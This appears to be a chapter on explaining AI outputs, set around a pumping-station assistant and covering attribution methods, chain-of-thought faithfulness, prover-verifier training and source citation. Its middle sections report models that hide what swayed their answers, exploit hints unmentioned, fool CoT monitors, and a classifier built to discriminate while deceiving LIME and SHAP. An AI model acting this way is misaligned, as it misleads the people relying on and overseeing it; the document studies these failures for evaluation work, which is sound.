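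Later work has extended and qualified these 2018 results. *FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the scrambling test on a crop disease classifier, using 40 apple images. It compared each map with the original by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels and 0 means no relation. After the researchers scrambled the final layer, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after they scrambled the next block, and fell to 0.32 or below only when the scrambling reached earlier blocks. SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in the 2018 shuffled-label test, so a method's good result in one test on one network is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

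The test has weaknesses too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test by highlighting the right object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input image survives the scrambling.

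A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a method, and a low score shows only that the method responds to the weights. Before relying on maps from a thermal camera, the station would be wise to ask the supplier for both kinds of test on that model.

### Models built to look fair

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can choose what LIME and SHAP report. In one experiment, they used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate, which look quite different from real ones. The combined system applied the racist rule to real records but switched to a harmless rule for altered copies, using an invented feature unrelated to race.

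LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP ranked a feature other than race first for 84% of them. When the harmless rule used two invented features, that share fell to 67%, because SHAP requires attributions to add up, which tends to spread credit over several features. Results were similar on data about crime rates and loans.

The system built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original classifier on all the real test records, but the one built to fool SHAP matched it on 91% of defendants and only 75% of cases in the crime data.

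The attack's obvious weakness is that the system must keep discriminating on real records. An auditor who ran the system on those records and compared its predictions by race would find the bias without using any explanation. That check is easy when the auditor already suspects race, but harder when nobody knows which input to look at.

Researchers have proposed ways to repair these explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) offers a defence against this attack. Sarpong and Commey recommend using only realistic altered copies, for example by having another model generate them, but someone then has to validate that model too.

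An honest supplier can run into the same weakness. If the pump predictor's training data included no cold bearings with severe vibration, its output for that combination is unreliable, but LIME and SHAP may still use that output to explain an ordinary alarm.

### Explanations that conflict

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on one prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said this often happened to them. One described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusal.

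The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same place for less than a tenth of the top 11 positions. On photographs, agreement depended heavily on the level of detail. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

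Recent work explains much of this disagreement but doesn't remove it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to differences in how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions. It also searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a conflict between methods only if the methods share the same reference and other assumptions. Otherwise, the conflict resembles the pump example, where changing the reference moved all the credit to vibration.

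*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning but notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. LIME and SHAP gave the same two numbers for the pump, and neither showed the interaction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. That may spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful.

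Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) instead applied one method, SHAP, to five kinds of model on 24 datasets. It compared only cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, their rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. For defendants whom a tree-based model and a linear model both rated high-risk, the tree-based model gave most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age.

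Some of that gap may come from how the study defines agreement. Risks of 0.51 and 0.99 can both count as "yes", so two models may agree on the answer while differing a lot on the score that SHAP explains. Each attribution may also be accurate for its own model. The station still has a practical problem, because replacing its predictor with an equally accurate one could change the reasons given for the same alarm on the same pump.

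### Using models that people can read

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than opaque models with explanations added. According to Slack and colleagues' summary of her argument, a post-hoc explanation may not be faithful to the model, and it presents correlations rather than information about the original computation. A short decision tree or a points scorecard avoids this problem because its printed form is the whole computation. For the two-reading pump, the model would be a table of four risks, and the operator could see that the danger comes from the combination of readings.

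*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and in Thackshanaramana's study the linear model averaged 79.2% accuracy and the best tree-based model 82.7%, all with default settings. But a plain linear model is only one readable option, and a poor one for this pump, since it can't represent the interaction unless someone adds a term for it. A tree that checks two conditions represents the interaction exactly.

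A readable model can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. In the station's earlier figures, 5% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, so they missed errors in 1% of recommendations. If a readable model were wrong 6% of the time, fewer errors would get past reviewers as long as they caught just over 83% of them and nothing else changed. The station could ask the supplier to train both kinds of model on the station's data and report the difference in accuracy.

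Readable models don't suit every task. Nobody can write a useful scorecard based on the individual pixels of a thermal image, and a decision tree with 300 questions is too long for people to follow in practice. A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are right, so a stuck sensor would cause errors in a four-line table just as it would in a neural network.

### Relying on validated accuracy

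Another response is to stop explaining individual predictions and ask only for strong evidence that the system works. London made this argument for medicine in 2019. According to Buijsman's summary, London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable can lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that health care should prioritize thorough validation over current methods for explaining individual predictions. The failures of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps support part of this position, because users lose little by giving up a misleading explanation.

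The accuracy a system needs depends on the stakes. On the station's figures, if reviewers still catch 80% of errors, human review costs more than it saves once fewer than about 0.75% of recommendations are wrong. A predictor that reliably stayed below that error rate could reasonably trigger action without an explanation for each case. But validation only gives an average over cases like those tested, and a new type of pump or a failed sensor can produce cases unlike them, so the station would have to keep measuring the error rate after installation.

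In a reply published in *Minds and Machines*, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter, but points out that in high-stakes work a person usually stands between the AI system and the outcome. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people used a system that was right 86% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for a control group without the system, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters in 2022. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate.

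Buijsman adds that decisions improve over time when people can contest them and engineers can correct the cause of a mistake. Someone who accepts the facts can dispute the reasoning only if they know what it was.

This is a good argument against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but a weaker one for explanations. Buijsman concedes that showing people feature importance scores has brought little or no improvement in experiments, though a few studies found that explanations designed to make checking easier did help. Someone who cares only about outcomes could also respond to the hotel review results by removing the person, since the system alone scored 86%. Or they could test the person and the system together and keep whichever arrangement makes the fewest mistakes. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to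 reject it. The remaining argument for explanations is that people affected by a decision have an interest in being able to understand and contest it.

The paper proposes giving AI a different role, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. One system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, and doctors then decide based on test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the patient was sent for further tests if either flagged the scan.

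At the pumping station, the predictor could recommend that a technician measure vibration at the bearing or take an oil sample. The duty engineer could then justify stopping the pump from the result alone. The check takes time, so it suits faults that develop over hours or days.

### Keeping attributions for developers

The station could also show attribution charts only to the people who build the predictor, since a misleading chart might lead an operator to stop the wrong pump. Engineers and data scientists were already the main users of such tools in the 2019 interviews on deployment. A developer can test an attribution. If a chart attributes much of a prediction to a pump's serial number, she can remove that input, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls. She might lose an afternoon if the chart is misleading.

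Explanations computed after a prediction can still mislead developers. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a method whose saliency maps don't depend on the model can't help anyone debug that model. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and could not use them effectively for debugging.

A developer can test an explanation tool on her model before she relies on it. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. For the pump predictor, the developer could add a meaningless maintenance code to most of the failure records and train a copy of the model. If changing the code switches the copy's alarm on and off but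 SHAP assigns the code little importance, she has little reason to expect SHAP to reveal a shortcut that got into the data by accident.

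## Whether a language model's stated reasoning can be relied on

The station's fault predictor outputs only a number, which a separate program has to explain. The assistant that advises on procedures is a language model, so it writes its own reasons in ordinary sentences. An operator can read these reasons far more easily than a SHAP chart, but they may still leave out what produced the advice. Their reliability depends partly on when the model wrote them.

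### Reasoning written before and after the answer

Many current language models write a chain of thought before they answer, a series of intermediate steps that is often much longer than the answer. Since a model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, every step becomes input for later steps and for the answer. If the model writes "12 minutes is longer than 10" before it recommends anything, that sentence can influence the recommendation. If it first writes "Stop the pump" and then explains why, the explanation is post-hoc and cannot have influenced the recommendation.

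*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, while other parts did more exact addition. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school.

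Text written before the answer can also be unfaithful. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* recounts a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person solves a problem at a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds, and before each loss she can write down one word. The words help her reach a solution, but none records what she was thinking in the ten seconds before she wrote it. A model's chain of thought may likewise help it reach an answer without describing the computation behind each word.

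Users often can't read the original chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers several display modes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention two reasons for withholding the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The station should ask its supplier whether operators will see the chain of thought, a summary of it, or only the reasons in the final message, because something that influenced the advice may appear in one but not another.

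### The hint test

To find out whether stated reasoning leaves out a real influence, researchers plant one that they control. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
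4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. A few switches may be due to chance, since many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

OpenAI ran a related test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It used a second AI model, the monitor, to detect from Astra's chain of thought whether a planted influence had affected the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor did worse than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. But in health questions where the planted influence was a patient's opinion, the monitor did worse with Astra even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of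 thought gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a doctor who sees only the final answer would be better off with Astra in this respect.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the four steps on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Rates also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

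| Hint added to the question | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

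The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most likely to occur at the pumping station. An operator who types "I think we have to stop it, don't you?" is giving the assistant her opinion, and if she asks again, the assistant's first answer is part of its input. Her opinion or that earlier answer could change the advice while the stated reasons mention only temperature.

Models also tend to leave acknowledgements of a hint out of the final answer. Using a rougher, keyword-based method, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, in 0.5% only the final answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. A reviewer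 who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases.

The test goes back to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe. In one version, the correct answer was always in the same position in the prompt's example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

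Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another part of the study, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

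Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and a possible update to the model as reasons for the gap. Judging the same data a second way raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. With differences this large, the station can't use a published rate to predict how often its own assistant will leave something out of its stated reasons. The station could run the test itself on 100 past cases, adding a line to each saying that the shift supervisor wants the pump stopped, and read the stated reasons wherever the advice changes.

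Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These last two models often failed to mention Anthropic's hints, so a low contradiction rate does not guarantee that a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer.

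Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any account in words must compress a very large computation, and a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but an incomplete account can mislead an operator just as badly if it omits what determined the model's answer.

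The hint test also misses some kinds of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that a model may need to write something to reach its answer even if the words don't describe the computation they support. Researchers look for this by altering or removing steps and checking whether the answers get worse. The exact wording might also carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing it would lower the model's performance. OpenAI has found no evidence of such hidden reasoning in Astra. In an audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published a set of tests covering all of these failures.

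### When the task requires written reasoning

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps are correct, the answer depends on them, and they include every relevant cause. To test dependence, they propose turning a statement in the reasoning into its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. If a tester changes "12 minutes" to "2 minutes" in the assistant's reasoning and it still advises stopping the pump, the duration was not a real reason for the advice. In one case they cite, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 in the next step without correcting the earlier figure, so its final answer was right but did not follow from the written steps.

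The paper argues that chains of thought are still useful for communicating with experts and finding mistakes, but that people should not assume, without further tests, that a chain of thought shows how the model works. In a sample of recent research, 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems made this untested assumption.

The strongest reply comes from Emmons and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that the failures occur on questions a model can answer without writing anything down, so it can settle on an answer first and rationalise it afterwards. A model can do only limited computation per word, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see, and use them later. Later work partly supports this. The survey *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the written steps when the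 problem needs more computation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result, that planted information is easier to detect when it shapes the intermediate steps than when it mainly affects the final response.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the reply on difficult problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid conditions. They compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis with and without one fact about the patient, sampling at least 1,000 chains of thought in each condition where precision required it. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

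R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then at least 20% of its correct answers depended on knowing it. If fewer than 20% of the chains of thought behind correct answers use the patient's sex as a reason, some of them have left out a real influence.

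The researchers then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either one.

Rationalisation can't account for this, because the model had no answer to rationalise before it started writing. Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be essential for one part of a task while another factor affects the answer without appearing in the text. For instance, a model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then allow for the patient's age without mentioning it. In the thyroid cases, the influence seems to have been spread more widely through the reasoning. When the researchers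 added the missing fact only after the model had settled on its answer, the effect was 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come through the earlier steps.

The experiments used fairly small open models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers expect a model's reasoning to reveal a factor if the model has to work on it for long enough. But the range of tasks that require written reasoning is shrinking. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

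Even before Astra, the assistant would not have needed a chain of thought to produce the pump advice, because comparing 92 with 90 and 12 with 10 takes very little computation. The reply by Emmons and colleagues therefore gives the operator little reason to trust the assistant's account of how it reached that advice. It would give more reason if the assistant had to diagnose a fault from three weeks of readings.

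### A report of what the model did, or an argument to check

The operator can read the assistant's reasons as a report of what it did, for example that it examined the vibration trend and found nothing unusual. She can also read them as an argument that the pump should stop because the bearing is above the limit and the procedure requires a stop above the limit. The hint test is evidence against trusting the report, but it matters less for the argument, which she can check without knowing how the model came to write it.

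A sound argument is enough for a calculation that the operator can redo herself, even if the argument does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The same was true of the route through Fok and Weld's maze.

Advice about what to do is harder to check in this way, because one further fact can reverse it without making any stated step false. Suppose revision 5 is in force and the assistant advises keeping the pump running because the bearing is at 92 °C and the limit is 95 °C. Both figures and the comparison are correct. But the assistant hasn't mentioned that vibration has doubled in the past hour, so an operator who verified every sentence could still wreck the pump by following the advice.

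Unfaithful reasoning makes such omissions more likely. If a supervisor's remark tipped the advice towards running, the assistant can still defend that advice using only true facts that favour running. Similarly, in the thyroid cases, the stated reasons may well support the diagnosis, but a doctor who reads them won't learn that the patient's sex affected it, and so can't judge whether it should have.

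A sound argument is therefore enough only if the reader can check every step and can independently tell that nothing decisive is missing. In a calculation, the question usually contains everything relevant. At the station, the written procedure can help the operator check for omissions, because it lists the conditions for stopping a pump and the exceptions. An unfamiliar fault may have no such list, and she would need to look through the other readings herself before acting.

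Access to a model's reasoning doesn't always make the model easier to check. In OpenAI's tests, AI monitors generally did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions. However, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British government test in which an AI checker missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

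### A layout for the pump advice

An operator who is told only that the bearing is too hot has almost nothing to check. The table presents the advice from revision 4 in five lines, with invented details.

| Line | What the assistant displays | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Bearing temperature 92 °C for 12 minutes, sensor T1, at 14:20 | The gauge and the trend for T1 |
| Rule | Revision 4, clause 6.2: stop the pump after 10 minutes above 90 °C | The clause, and whether revision 4 is in force |
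| Inference | 92 is above 90 and 12 minutes is longer than 10, so clause 6.2 requires a stop | The two comparisons |
| Exception considered | Clause 6.3 allows the pump to keep running if the standby is out of service. The standby is available, so the exception does not apply | The status of the standby pump |
| What would change the advice | A current limit above 92 °C, or a second sensor reading below 90 °C | The register of procedures and sensor T2 |

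The last line describes what evidence would count against the advice. Here it would lead the operator to check the register, where she would find revision 5. A model asked only to justify its advice may not mention such evidence.

The layout doesn't make the reasoning faithful, because a model can choose its advice first and then fill in all five lines to support it. The "Exception considered" line is especially easy to misread. The operator can verify that the standby pump is available, but not that the model considered anything. A supplier can also make it harder for the model to give selective reasons by having ordinary software copy the reading from the sensor log and the rule from the procedure, along with every exception attached to that rule. The model would then have to address each exception, including those that count against its advice.

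A developer can use the last line to test the model by replaying the case with sensor T2 reading 85 °C. If the assistant still advises stopping, the line misdescribes how it behaves. This test doesn't require access to the model's chain of thought. Davies and Bearman cite research by Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 leading models and argued that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. For safety-critical advice, it would still be wise to replay a sample of cases from the station's own pumps.

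### Training models to write reasoning that others can check

The layout relies on instructions to the model, but developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts when it plays the "helpful" role, and for wrong ones that the verifier accepts when it plays the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

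During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had taken no part in the game and worked under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same method can also produce more convincing errors. Which prover a supplier's training resembles matters a great deal to a buyer, because a model trained only to win reviewers' approval is rewarded for writing like the sneaky prover whenever it is wrong.

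The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. The first learns only to solve problems. The second, called the translator, then learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, without changing the answer. By the definitions used here, the translator's text is a post-hoc explanation. A reader can use it as an argument to check, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a record of how the first model found the answer.

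Grade-school maths suits this kind of training because each problem has a known answer, which developers need to assign rewards, and the question contains all the relevant facts. A pumping station has few past cases in which anyone knows for certain whether stopping was right, and a verifier that sees only the written solution can't detect a vibration reading that the solution leaves out. To use such training, the station's operators would have to give the verifier all the sensor readings and the current procedure, and reward it for finding omissions.

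## Attaching sources a user can check

The five-line layout for the pump advice helps the operator only if its "Reading" and "Rule" lines are correct and current. A language model can write "revision 4, clause 6.2" without having read the clause, even if no such clause exists. The station therefore has to do much of the work of attaching sources before anyone asks the assistant a question, by deciding which documents count and how software will access them.

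### The steps in order

The order matters because later steps can't repair an error in an earlier one. If the station indexes the wrong revision, even a better search will take the operator to the wrong clause.

1. Find the source of record for each kind of fact. At the pumping station, this might be the register of procedures for temperature limits, the sensor log for readings and the maintenance system for the state of the standby pump. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, advise teams to find out which program produced an engineering document and ask the engineers what else that program can export. The document may be only a printed view of the real source.
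2. Record the version and date. Besides its revision number, a procedure needs the date it came into force and the date the station copied it into the index. When a new revision arrives, the station should replace the whole document, because an index that mixes clauses from revisions 4 and 5 can produce a rule that was never in force.
3. Retrieve the exact passage and copy its words. A model that restates "at or above 90 °C" as "above 90 °C" has changed the limit.
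4. Link each claim to its own passage. "The bearing is at 92 °C, the limit is 90 °C and the standby is available" makes three claims that need three sources, so a single link at the end leaves two of them without support. The comparison between 92 and 90 needs no source beyond the two figures.
5. Show conflicts between sources. If the bearing's two temperature sensors disagree, the operator should see both readings. If the manufacturer's manual allows 100 °C, she should see that too, along with the station's rule on which document takes precedence.
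6. Decline to advise when nothing supports the claim, as the station's requirement sheet already demands. The notice should distinguish a missing source, which the operator may be able to find herself, from a question that the system can't handle at all.

Showing conflicts is probably the hardest step to automate, because a search for text that supports a claim tends to miss text that contradicts it. The station can reduce this problem by having software fetch every clause that sets a bearing temperature limit before the model writes anything.

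### Why a passage is cheaper to check than a document

If a link opens a whole document, the operator has to find the relevant passage herself. Suppose she has five minutes in all and needs three of them to find clause 6.2 in a 40-page pump procedure. In Lijo's model of checking, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, she has a 33% chance of catching one that is there in the remaining two minutes. If the link opens the clause in ten seconds, she has nearly all of the five minutes to check, and her chance rises to 62%.

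Most published methods cite large units of text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of these, 43% cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% anything smaller. The search ended in February 2025, when sentence-level citation was already growing faster than document- or paragraph-level citation.

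A cited sentence can include details the reader doesn't need and still lack context they do need. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using the question of when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence that gives the year, 1981, also lists threats to the reef, which don't help answer the question. It refers only to "the reef", so a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which reef it means. The researchers would highlight the clause with the date and an earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

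Chen and colleagues applied this standard by hand to 800 examples. In 120, the right citation was one whole sentence. In another 280, a whole sentence would have included irrelevant text, and the remaining 400 needed several separate pieces. The proportions may differ for technical manuals, since some of the examples came from a question set designed to require facts from more than one place. They did not time any readers, so the time saved is inferred from the amount of text to read.

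Procedures often have the same problem as the reef passage. A clause such as "It may then run for a further 10 minutes" is useless without the lines that show what "it" and "then" refer to.

When the advice is about what to do, the operator also needs to see anything that could reverse it. A highlight on clause 6.2 lets the operator confirm the limit but leaves out the exception in clause 6.3. The station can open the procedure at clause 6.2 and highlight the few words that contain the limit, so the exception is visible just below.

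The removal test for faithful citations can fail when a source repeats a fact. In another example from Chen and colleagues, two sentences in the source text give Dispur as the capital of Assam. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other remains, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither influenced the model. The tester would have to remove both to see whether they did.

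### Four ways to produce citations

The simplest method is to have the model write citations as it answers. Software numbers the retrieved passages, and the prompt asks the model to put the matching number after each claim. The model predicts these numbers the way it predicts the rest of its text, so it can cite passage 2 for a claim that came from passage 3 or from its training. Developers can include examples of good citations in the prompt or train the model further on them. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriCite* that performance depends heavily on which examples the prompt contains, and that training requires many annotated answers from the relevant field. A pumping station is unlikely to have many such answers.

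Alternatively, a separate program can match sources to the finished text. It might compare words, but "the pump must stop above 90 °C" and "the pump need not stop above 90 °C" share almost all of their words even though they contradict each other. The developer also has to decide how much similarity is enough. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, is more accurate, but Qian and colleagues note that such models do poorly when a claim needs several sources. For example, the advice to stop the pump follows only from the reading and the clause together.

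A more basic weakness of matching sources to an answer afterwards is that the program starts with a claim and looks for support. The source it finds may have had no influence on the answer, and the program may never find evidence against the claim.

VeriCite instead checks the evidence before the model writes its final answer:

1. A model drafts an answer from all the retrieved passages and cites them. An entailment model discards any statement that the cited passages don't support.
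2. The model then considers each passage separately and, if the passage is useful, writes an answer based on it alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, reusing the citations already attached.

In tests on five open models, this generally improved the citations, and the entailment checks accounted for much of the gain. The answers did not always improve. On questions that asked for an explanation, all five models covered fewer of the expected points than with the best alternative method. On questions that required facts from several passages, three models did worse than with the best alternative, one of them by almost ten percentage points. Qian and colleagues suggest that the evidence-selection step may not suit such questions well.

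Another weakness is that none of VeriCite's three stages checks the text produced by the final rewrite. A model that merges "stop after 10 minutes" with "unless the standby is out of service" could drop the exception but keep both citations. The entailment checks also don't detect an outdated source such as revision 4.

In the fourth method, ordinary software retrieves the evidence by fixed rules, rather than leaving retrieval to the model. It shows the evidence to the user and gives the model a copy to explain. The model may still describe the evidence wrongly, but it can't change what the user sees next to its description. The software can answer only the kinds of questions its developers planned for, and if it misinterprets a question, it will show accurate evidence about the wrong thing.

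### Finding the source of record at a gas power plant

GE Vernova uses fixed retrieval in an assistant at two gas power plants. A controller at such a plant runs a network of tens of thousands of function blocks, small operations such as comparing two numbers or combining several conditions. Signals carry values from one block to the next. When certain protection signals become true, the controller automatically shuts down, or "trips", the turbine to protect it. An engineer then works backwards through the block diagrams to find the conditions that could have caused the trip. According to Fu and Gabriel, this tracing alone can take hours.

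The assistant helps engineers analyse trips and investigate alarms. The plants don't allow operational data to leave the site, so all the software, including the language model and the database, runs on one local server. The assistant can read alarms and recorded measurements but cannot operate any equipment. An engineer analysing a trip probably has more time to check the sources than the operator at the pumping station, because the turbine has already stopped.

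The developers first tried to build the database from the document that engineers normally exchange, a 6,979-page PDF of one controller's logic. They gave an image of each page to a vision language model and asked it to list the blocks, signals, connections and equations. The results for individual pages looked plausible, but on a sample of 100 pages, the model Qwen 3.5-397B got 75% of the equations exactly right.

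Over the whole document, that figure fell to 36%. Only about half of the connections the model reported were real (a precision of 0.51), even though the test didn't require it to identify the exact input or output on each block. A trace depends on a chain of connections, and if errors occurred at random, a chain of five would be entirely real only about 3% of the time. The developers couldn't measure how many real connections the model had missed, because the PDF pages don't fully line up with the controller's records.

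Fu and Gabriel attribute much of this to the document. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, and the model reported blocks and signals on them that did not exist. Printed labels didn't always match the controller's internal names. The model read one page at a time, so it missed any connection that continued on another page. Some errors reversed the logic, for example when the model left out a "not" in an equation. Later stages of the software used the results without checking them again, so the mistakes carried through to every trace and explanation.

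The developers then asked controls engineers where the PDF came from. They learned that the program used to write the control logic could export that logic directly as a table called the Block Pin Report. GE Vernova makes the program, and the developers work at the company's research centre, but they had not known about the report because engineers didn't usually exchange it.

Each row in the table describes one input or output of one block and names the connected signal. The table for the same controller has 168,220 rows. A laptop can turn it into a database in under 10 seconds, whereas reading the PDF had taken 3.1 hours on four specialised processors. For a plant with seven controllers, the database contains about 221,000 items, mostly blocks and signals, and takes less than 30 seconds to build.

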